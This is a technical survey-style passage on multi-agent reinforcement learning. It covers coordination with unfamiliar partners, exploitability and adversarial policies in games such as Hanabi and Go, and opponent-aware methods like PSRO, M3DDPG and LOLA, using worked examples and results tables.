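Sometimes no natural rule determines which policy to choose. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, one player has an additional task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. After a mismatch, other-play can then have one particular player change levers while the other stays. This scores higher than choosing at random again, so no optimal method in the label-free game would choose at random. But either player could be the one to change, and two designers may decide differently. Choosing at random would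 avoid that disagreement. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that designers share only general ideas, not code, seeds or parameters, but they admit that nobody has yet defined this precisely.

Adding a third lever removes the tie, as in a version of the game that Muglich and colleagues tested. After a match, repeating is the only choice that needs no further agreement, and after a mismatch, both players can switch to the one lever that neither has used. The second round always succeeds, so the expected return is 4/3 if a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. All five of their agents learned exactly the six ways of shuffling the levers. With only two levers, the learned symmetries fail for the same reason as the true ones.

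### Conventions that no relabelling removes

Some conventions have nothing to do with symmetry. One of the other-play agents in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt this convention, because all colours mean the same thing, but a new partner has no way of guessing it.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevent such codes by changing how agents interpret what their partner has done. An agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, and that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, a hint that a card is green tells the partner only that it is green. The value of an action is

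$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h_i)}\big[\,R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\,\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the full history of the game, including what the agent can't see, and $B_{\pi_0}$ is the probability of each history if everyone had followed $\pi_0$. $\tau'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the value of $\tau'$ if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from then on. The new policy favours actions with higher values, and a temperature sets how strongly.

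Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning leads to a single policy for any given $\pi_0$ and temperature. Self-play can reach many policies because each agent's beliefs depend on the convention the pair is still developing. Off-belief learning fixes the beliefs in advance, so each decision has one answer once the later decisions are settled.

In a small example game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. She can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to show him the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob earns the team 10 points for a right guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and can decline to guess and earn 0.5. Pairs trained by self-play use the light as a code, which earns 10 points with a partner who learned the same code and loses 10 otherwise.

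With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random and declines to guess, so using the light earns Alice 0.5 points. Showing him the animal earns 10 − 5 = 5, and Alice chose this in all ten independently trained pairs, both with her own partner and with strangers. Training Alice with a random partner would not have worked, because a random Bob guesses badly even when he can see the animal, so she would end the game for 1 point.

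Developers can repeat the procedure, using the policy from one round as $\pi_0$ for the next. At level 2, agents assume that their partner gives useful factual hints instead of acting at random, so they can infer more from its choices. Hu and colleagues tested four levels in Hanabi, including games with two unfamiliar partners, one that signals mainly with colours and one that imitates games people had played online.

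| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With colour agent | With human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

A score of nearly 21 points without any conventions is surprisingly high, and suggests that most of the skill in Hanabi does not depend on secret codes. Other-play agents tend to signal with numbers, which explains their poor score with the colour agent. Higher levels did not help with every partner; with an agent that signals with numbers, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

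Off-belief learning guarantees a unique policy only if players take turns. In a game where both players act once at the same time, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Developers can put the players in an artificial order and hide the first move from the second player, but they then have to agree on the order.

Off-belief learning removes arbitrary codes, but it doesn't solve the lever game because it doesn't lead players to the option that stands out. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each of the nine levers is worth 0.1 and the odd lever only 0.09. The second player therefore chooses randomly among the nine, the first does the same, and they average 0.11. Muglich and colleagues report a similar failure in their three-lever game.

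### Keeping agents undecided

Agents can also avoid arbitrary choices without a list of symmetries or a model of beliefs, if training prevents them from committing too early. Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for unpredictable actions has this effect. With weight $\alpha$ on the bonus, training can only come to rest where

$$\pi_i(a \mid h_i) \propto \exp\big(Q_i^\pi(h_i, a)/\alpha\big)$$

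so a larger $\alpha$ weakens every preference.

In the game with actions X, Y and Z, suppose both players choose X and Y with probability $p$ each, and then one starts to favour X slightly, choosing it with probability $d$ higher than Y. X is now worth $4d$ more than Y to the other player, who then favours X by about $4pd/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is greater than $4p$, which happens from about $\alpha = 1.1$, each response is weaker than the one before and the preference dies out. In the experiments, players stopped settling on X or Y at some $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.2.

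Above the threshold, training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable options alike. It may still act quite randomly, so Forkel and colleagues make it always take its most likely action after training. The proof covers small games with exact gradients. An earlier version also covered the noisy gradients used in practice, but they found a mistake and withdrew that result, though they still believe it is true.

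In two-player Hanabi, the resulting score of 24.45 is slightly higher than the 24.30 from the paper's own version of off-belief learning. Each run took more than 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning. Raising the weight had an even larger effect with three players, where an increase from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28.

The method fails when a good plan needs a reliable partner. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat and dog game, showing Bob the animal can lower the score by 8 points, which would still leave a gain of 2 if he guessed correctly. But while the bonus is large enough to keep the agents from forming a code, Bob guesses too erratically for Alice to risk the 8 points, so she ends the game and takes 1 point. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents had become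 too random to learn effectively.

### When nothing stands out

In the lever game, players can coordinate by choosing the one lever that differs from the others. In Benintendi and colleagues' card game, two players have to pick the same card out of five, but no card differs from the rest. Other-play agents scored no better than chance with any partner, and high-entropy training did not help. The players need some way to reach an agreement during the game.

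MATE, a method from Benintendi and colleagues, adds to other-play by letting agents see what their partner is looking at. Each agent's network produces an attention map that shows which parts of the image it weights most. At every step, each agent receives its partner's map from the previous step, translated into the receiving agent's labels.

Attention could itself become a secret code, so another training term ties it to objects that matter in the game:

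$$\ell^i_t = \sum_e q^j_t(e)\,\log \frac{1}{p^i_t(e)}$$

Here $p^i_t(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$ at step $t$. Training lowers the average of $\ell^i_t$ over both agents and all steps. The target $q^j_t(e)$ is larger the sooner partner $j$ will focus on that object, so each agent learns to attend to the objects its partner will soon focus on.

In the card game, players have seven steps to look at the cards before choosing. MATE scored 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play (chance is 0.2). Scores fell to chance without the partner's attention map or the link to objects. Without other-play, pairs scored perfectly in self-play but no better than chance with partners they hadn't trained with. Agents without attention maps had no channel for reaching an agreement, so the game shows that MATE's channel works, but not that attention is better than a simpler signal such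 as pointing.

In a second game, two agents have to collect apples together on a grid. IPPO scored 0.36 in self-play and 0.23 in cross-play, while MATE scored 0.46 in self-play and 0.45 in cross-play. In OvercookedV2, MATE had the highest cross-play score, at 132.2, compared with 125.3 (standard error 14.4) for high-entropy training and 116.8 (standard error 10.9) for other-play. With standard errors that large, the differences could be chance. The agents' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much attention could help.

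MATE still needs a list of symmetries and a program that detects relevant objects during training. In deployment, every partner has to share a map of its attention in a compatible form. That is a lot to agree on in advance. A person could not provide such a map without something like an eye tracker, and Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners.

### When the world is less symmetric than the policy

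Developers also use symmetries to make learning faster, since an agent that has learned to handle one situation can then handle its mirror image. They can build the symmetry into the network, add relabelled copies of the training data, or let several agents share one set of parameters. The first option forces the policy to satisfy

$$\pi(\phi(a) \mid \phi(h)) = \pi(a \mid h)$$

for every symmetry $\phi$. Policies with this property are called equivariant. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed such a network for Hanabi. It coordinated better with strangers than other methods that use symmetries, and it could also improve policies after training.

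One way to make a finished policy respect a symmetry is to average it over all its relabelled versions. In 2025 experiments by Muglich and colleagues, averaging over the colours raised the median cross-play score of other-play agents from 8.14 to 8.70, but that of ordinary IPPO agents only from 0.12 to 0.14. Removing the preference for certain colours does little for a pair that disagrees about everything else.

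The constraint does harm if the real world lacks the symmetry. Suppose a robot can open one of two doors that look alike, and the left one is jammed. Swapping the doors leaves the robot's observations unchanged, so the constraint makes it open each door with probability ½. It earns an average reward of 0.5, whereas a robot free to treat the doors differently would soon learn to open the right-hand one and earn 1. Training on mirrored copies of the data has a similar effect, because mirroring adds a false success at the left-hand door for every real success at the right-hand one.

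The symmetry would do no harm if the robot could see which door is jammed. Swapping the doors would then change the observation too, and an equivariant policy could open the door that isn't jammed. Before building a symmetry into a network, developers need to check whether the agent can observe everything that makes the options different.

*Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a way to measure how far a symmetry is from being exact. A function $f$ is $\epsilon$-partially equivariant if relabelling its input and relabelling its output give results that differ by at most $\epsilon$:

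$$\lVert K_g[f(x)] - f(L_g[x]) \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

Here $L_g$ relabels the input and $K_g$ relabels the output, and an exact symmetry has $\epsilon = 0$. In the door example, $f$ is the reward. If the left door is slightly slow and gives a reward of 0.9, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the equivariant robot loses 0.05. If the door is jammed, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the robot loses 0.5. Over many steps, small errors can add up to a larger loss.

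Errors can also spread from the place where the symmetry fails. A critic estimates the value of a state partly from the states that follow it, so a critic that has to value both doors at 0.5 also undervalues every route to the working door and overvalues every route to the jammed one. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) addresses this problem by adding networks that predict where the symmetry fails and gates that switch to an ordinary network there. This method learned faster and more robustly than ordinary reinforcement learning, exactly equivariant networks and earlier approximate methods.

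The additional networks lengthen training, and the method helps only when the symmetry fails in some places but holds in others. When something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere, the method mostly uses the ordinary network and gains little. These results come from control tasks, which do not require unfamiliar agents to coordinate. *PEnGUiN* (2025) applies partial equivariance to multi-agent learning, using networks that represent agents and their relations as a graph.

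Sharing parameters between agents assumes that they are interchangeable. Suppose a strong robot earns 1 point for carrying a heavy crate, a weak robot earns nothing for trying, and either earns 0.6 for carrying a light one. If they share a policy and its input doesn't reveal which robot is acting, trying a heavy crate earns 0.5 on average, less than carrying a light one. Both robots therefore carry light crates and earn 1.2 together, when they could earn 1.6 if the strong robot carried a heavy crate instead.

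Telling the network which robot it controls solves this, but it brings back the original difficulty, because a team can build conventions on identity numbers, such as robot 1 always going first. A description of what each robot can do is safer, because a stranger could work out the same division of labour from it. The policy still has to learn what the description means, though, and Mahajan and colleagues' agents often failed to do so.

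## Why does a strong competitive policy lose to unfamiliar opponents?

In a two-player game with directly opposed interests, self-play can produce a policy that beats the best human players but loses to an opponent that most amateurs would beat. Such games should be easier than teamwork, because the players have no convention to agree on, and they even have policies that guarantee a minimum result against every opponent. But self-play often fails to reach those policies.

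### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's expected return, so that player 2's is $-u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and player 1's return there is the value of the game, $v$. For every possible opponent $\pi_2$,

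$$u(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \geq u(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) = v$$

If some $\pi_2$ reduced player 1's average payoff below $v$, player 2 would earn more by switching to it, and the pair would not be an equilibrium. So player 1 averages at least $v$, however its opponent was trained. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that, by the minimax theorem, the equilibrium policy is also the best choice against an opponent that always finds the best response. Two developers don't need to find the same equilibrium, because each equilibrium policy guarantees its own player's value against any opponent.

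The guarantee is only a minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even against any opponent. Against an opponent that always plays rock, always playing paper would win 1 point a round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calls this difference the best-response gain.

### Exploitability, and why self-play can miss it

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. It is the most that an opponent can gain beyond the value of the game:

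$$\text{expl}(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against a copy of itself, it breaks even. Against an opponent that always plays paper, it earns

$$0.5 \cdot (-1) + 0.3 \cdot 0 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = -0.3$$

a round. It would gain 0.1 against constant rock and 0.2 against constant scissors, so paper is the best response and the policy's exploitability is 0.3. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, yet it also breaks even against itself. The score against a copy is the same for every policy in a symmetric zero-sum game, so it says nothing about how good the policy is.

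Published figures are not always comparable. Lanctot and colleagues add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, which gives 0.6 for two copies of the 50/30/20 policy. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses the average, which is 0.3 for the same two copies. Both measures are zero only at an equilibrium.

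Self-play can keep improving against its latest opponent without getting any closer to equilibrium. Paper beats the 50/30/20 policy, scissors beats paper, rock beats scissors, and the cycle repeats. Each new policy defeats the last, but all have an exploitability of 1. Their average over a full cycle, however, is the equilibrium. Fictitious play uses this by training each player against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In practice, developers train for a limited time, with approximate responses, and often keep only the latest network.

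How vulnerable a self-play policy is to unfamiliar opponents depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) tested a form of self-play that uses a running average as a moving reference, and found that it helped in games where ordinary self-play cycled. In a game without cycles, ordinary self-play was the hardest to exploit, and a newly trained opponent beat it only 25% of the time.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an opponent against a frozen copy of the policy and measure how much the opponent wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

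### More players, or partly shared interests

The guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, even when their gains and losses add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player loses 2 points and the others gain 1 each. If all three match, no one gains or loses points. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, with an average return of 0. It is also an equilibrium for all three to always choose heads, because a player who switched alone would lose 2 points.

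If a random player from the first equilibrium meets two players from the second, it differs from them half the time and loses 1 point a round on average. It loses even though all three follow equilibrium policies, because those policies come from different equilibria. This also happens with two players whose interests partly agree. Two robots that both swerve right are at an equilibrium, but either would crash into a robot that learned to swerve left. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) chose zero-sum games for their attacks partly because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving.

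Tests with more players can still find weaknesses, but they are easy to overinterpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and found that Solly became harder for them to exploit as its training went on. The same was true with three players, but in that test only one opponent learned, and copies of Solly took the other two seats. The result is therefore weak evidence about play against two unfamiliar opponents at once, the situation that causes the loss in the heads-or-tails game.

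### Territory Paint Wars

In a small experiment from April 2026, an agent lost most of its skill while its self-play results looked normal. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a game in which two agents move around a 10 × 10 grid and paint the tiles they occupy. At each step, an agent moves one tile or locks the tile it is on, so its opponent can never repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents learn with PPO in separate networks. Both see the whole board, so missing information cannot explain a failure.

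After 84,000 training episodes, the first agent won only 26.8% of games against an opponent that chose its actions at random. Singh traced this to five implementation errors, including one that repeated the tile-locking bonus at every step after a tile was locked. After the corrections, a new agent won 73.5% of games against the random opponent at episode 8,000, but only 21.6% by episode 12,000. It won about half of its games against its training opponent throughout, so the self-play win rate did not show this decline.

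Singh's explanation is that each agent specialised in beating the other. The remedy was to replace the training opponent with the random one in 20% of episodes, so that the agent maximised

$$0.8\, J(\pi_1, \pi_2) + 0.2\, J(\pi_1, \pi_{\text{random}})$$

Over ten training runs with this mixture, the agents won an average of 77.1% of games against the random opponent at episode 12,000, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The worst run reached 55.7% and the best 93.9%.

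The specialised pair cannot be an equilibrium in terms of wins and losses, although Singh describes it as an equilibrium between two narrow policies. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would win at least as often as it lost against any opponent, including a random one. The pair might have been close to an equilibrium for the training rewards, which are not zero-sum. An agent earns 0.5 points for each new lock, without directly reducing its opponent's reward, and only 1 point for winning the game.

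Mixing in random opponents was also not enough by itself. Singh removed the other corrections one at a time, with a single run for each:

| Version | Wins against the random opponent |
|---|---|
| All corrections and mixing (ten runs) | 77.1% |
| Without the reward for winning or losing | 87.1% |
| Without mixing | 21.6% |
| Without scaling all inputs to the same range | 12.6% |
| Without GAE, a standard way of crediting earlier actions | 9.6% |

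By episode 8,400, the agent without scaled inputs had won 97–100% of its recent self-play games. Singh attributes its later failure to faster specialisation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the agent's training, because a fifth of its games were against the same random opponent that it later lost to.

The collapse without mixing comes from one run, so it is unclear how often it would happen. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain it, since the 21.6% win rate is more than four standard deviations below the average with mixing. But the agent's win rate was 73.5% at episode 8,000, so stopping training then would have worked nearly as well as mixing in that run.

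The random opponent is also a limited test. It was part of the training mixture, so the 77.1% shows that agents kept their skill against a familiar opponent, not that they could handle a new one. Beating a random player proves little, although losing to one is clear evidence of a problem. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy, even always playing rock, breaks even against a random player. A 10 × 10 game can show that self-play scores may hide a collapse, but not how common this is in larger games or whether 20% is a good proportion there.

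Larger projects use more varied opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong players, a set of deliberately flawed policies and past versions of itself.

### Training against a growing collection of opponents

Lanctot and colleagues had already measured how much agents depend on the opponents they trained with. Their measure, joint policy correlation, gives the relative gap between self-play and cross-play.

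The main test was Laser Tag, a game in which two agents with a limited view each score a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The agent that is hit moves to a new position but loses no points, so the game is competitive but not zero-sum. The measure would not work in a zero-sum game because it uses the sum of both agents' returns, which would be zero for every pair.

To reduce the dependence, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which works in four steps:

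1. Start a collection for each player with one policy that acts at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies and record the average returns in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's move is to choose a policy. From it, compute a meta-strategy $\sigma_i$ for each player, which gives the probability of choosing each policy.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the others' meta-strategies. Add it to the collection and return to step 2.

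The new policy approximates a best response to the mixture:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} \approx \arg\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i} \sim \sigma_{-i}}\big[\,u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\,\big]$$

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players' collections contain only rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added. When the game has only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next policy added is scissors. Once all three moves are included, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything against it. Training only against the newest policy would have led from scissors back to rock, and the cycle would have repeated.

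The rule for choosing the meta-strategy determines the method. Putting all the weight on the newest policy produces the endless cycle, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, an older algorithm that always finds an equilibrium in finite two-player games. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it has to add every possible policy first. It also needs exact best responses, which deep reinforcement learning does not provide.

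Lanctot and colleagues give every policy in the collection at least a small probability, because a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents gets no practice in situations those opponents never create. The table grows quickly, to $K^n$ entries for $n$ players with $K$ policies each, so their grid-game experiments used a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). DCH trains a fixed number of levels at the same time and doesn't store the table.

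| Game | Self-play, independent | Cross-play, independent | Gap | Self-play, DCH | Cross-play, DCH | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Laser Tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Gathering apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 1% |
| Finding a path | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | −1% |

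The gaps here are calculated from the average scores. For the middle map, the paper reports 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match its averages. With either set of figures, independent learners lost a larger share of their points on larger maps, where they see less of the game, and DCH removed most of the loss. The last two games hardly depend on what the other agent does, so DCH had little loss to remove, and it lowered the scores.

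In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, Lanctot and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly. PSRO and DCH improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, a deep-learning version of fictitious play, but ended up more exploitable. They won more against a set of fixed opponents, probably because they had trained to recognise and punish weak play. A developer may therefore have to choose between safety against the most damaging opponent and higher winnings against ordinary ones.

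### Opponents trained to beat one policy

Gleave and colleagues searched directly for the opponents that a trained policy handles worst. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps against random older versions of their opponents. They froze each "victim" policy and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network.

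In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the adversary stopped it 86% of the time without ever standing up. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Against a normal blocker, however, hiding the position raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

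The runner fell because the adversary had found specific positions that disrupted it, not just because the blocker's behaviour was unfamiliar. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. In humanoid sumo, where falling over means losing, the adversaries had success rates of 88%, 62% and 45% against three victims, and the last two rates were lower than those of normal opponents. Adversaries also did poorly against four-legged robots, which had fewer joints.

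Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to handle a normal blocker. Training against both worked better, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. The new adversaries had to change tactics and trip the runner, which gave Gleave and colleagues some hope that repeated retraining might eventually work.

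### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so better play might have removed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search of possible moves. Its search is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

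Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo whose network they could query. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose under the computer rules KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, but a simple rule against premature passing stopped it completely. A second adversary, trained against KataGo with this rule, exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

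The second adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of games against the original program at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. It lost to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo, so Go has a rock-paper-scissors cycle even at this level.

These adversaries differ from typical unfamiliar opponents because they trained against the program they had to beat. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other programs. But other opponents can learn to use a weakness once someone finds it. A human expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked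 KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer assistance.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but further training of the adversary brought its win rate back up to 47% against a 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence on later versions, as well as two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer.

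| Defence | Visits per move | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
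| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. Every attack in the table uses some form of ring. Another attacker used a new trick, getting KataGo to needlessly give away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and the separate attacker failed when KataGo searched more. But Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo did not generalise well from one kind of ring to another, although people find all the kinds about equally easy to handle. The repeated repairs that Gleave and colleagues had hoped for gave only partial protection.

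The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program has little incentive to explore unusual positions when its opponent chooses moves the same way. They have not proven this, since they did not train a comparable Go program without self-play and do not rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

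*ResTNet* (2024), which combines the two types of network, reports significantly reducing the ring attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe a network of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable. These 2024 results appear to be the latest on defences in Go. Both research teams suggest PSRO and equilibrium-based methods as alternatives, but neither tested them. A larger collection of attacks might also help, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

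### Minimax training and its price

A cheaper approach is to imagine a hostile opponent during training instead of finding a real one. M3DDPG, an extension of MADDPG, does this in the critic. It assumes that the other agents will choose whatever actions are worst for agent $i$, within an allowed set $\mathcal{B}_{-i}$:

$$\max_{\theta_i} \min_{a_{-i} \in \mathcal{B}_{-i}} Q_i(o, a_i, a_{-i}), \qquad a_i = \mu_i(o)$$

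Here $\mu_i$ is the agent's policy, with parameters $\theta_i$, $o$ is the joint observation, and $Q_i$ is the critic's estimate of the agent's return. Finding the true minimum takes too much computation, as *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. M3DDPG therefore starts from the other agents' current actions and moves them one small step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest:

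$$a_{-i} \leftarrow a_{-i} - \alpha\, \nabla_{a_{-i}} Q_i(o, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose a robot can carry a light crate alone for 0.5 points or try to lift a heavy one with a partner. If the partner's effort is $e$, between 0 and 1, the heavy crate earns $3e - 1$. The partner has learned to make full effort, so lifting the heavy crate is worth 2. The gradient with respect to $e$ is 3, so M3DDPG reduces the assumed effort to $1 - 3\alpha$ and the estimated value to $2 - 9\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is 1.1, and the robot still chooses the heavy crate. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the estimate falls to 0.2, so the robot takes the light crate and earns 1.5 points less than it would have with its partner.

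*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found M3DDPG too pessimistic in cooperative and mixed cooperative-competitive tasks. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) likewise notes that its improvements are limited to adversarial tasks.

Even in a zero-sum game, the objective differs from finding an equilibrium, because the imagined opponent chooses after the agent's action is fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that can play any move can beat whichever one the agent picks, so every action is worth −1. The agent therefore cannot learn that playing each move a third of the time would guarantee an average payoff of 0.

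The single step also limits how much the caution protects the agent. *ROMAX* (2021) points out that the step searches only near the other agents' current behaviour, so a new opponent with a very different strategy can still do much more damage. For example, a goalkeeper that expects shots slightly to its left might learn to prepare for shots a little further left, but not for shots to its right.

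## What happens when an agent's model of the others is wrong?

M3DDPG prepares an agent for opponents whose actions are slightly worse for it than those it faced in training. Other methods try to predict what the other agents will do so that the agent can plan around it. The most demanding methods need the other agent's network and learning rule. Others need only its policy, a list of ways it might behave, or examples of its behaviour from training. The less demanding methods can be used more widely, but even these can fail when their assumptions are false.

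### Predicting how an opponent will learn

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method for agents that learn at the same time, each with its own reward. An ordinary learner improves its return $V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ given both agents' current parameters. A LOLA learner improves the return it would get after its opponent's next learning step:

$$\max_{\theta_1} V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

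Here $\eta$ is the opponent's learning rate. What the opponent learns depends on what agent 1 does, so agent 1 can influence the step as well as predict it. LOLA does this by differentiating through the step, which adds a second term to the ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V^1 + \eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V^1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V^2$$

The new term measures how a change in agent 1's parameters would redirect the opponent's learning, and how much agent 1 would gain from that.

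To calculate it, agent 1 needs the opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rate, and the opponent has to be a naive learner that follows its own gradient. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that the original paper also estimated the opponent's policy from its behaviour, which removes the need to know its parameters. The method still assumes that the opponent is a naive learner.

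LOLA's best-known success is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version that *LOQA* (2024) uses, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is always better in a single round, but LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, copying the other agent's previous move. This makes cooperation worthwhile for both.

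A simple market shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Two agents offer $x$ and $y$ crates for sale, and each crate sells for $12 - x - y$ points, so agent 1 earns $V^1 = x(12 - x - y)$. Its ordinary gradient is $12 - 2x - y$. The LOLA term adds $\eta x$, because offering more crates teaches a naive opponent to offer fewer. With $\eta = 0.5$, learning settles at these amounts:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Crates offered | Earnings |
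|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.5 and 11.5 |
| LOLA | Always offers 4 | 5.3 and 4 | 14.2 and 10.7 |

LOLA gains 2 points when its opponent is the ordinary learner it assumes. When both agents use LOLA, each floods the market with crates to make the other cut back. Neither cuts back, and both earn less than two ordinary learners would. An opponent that never learns won't cut back either, so the extra crates only lower the price.

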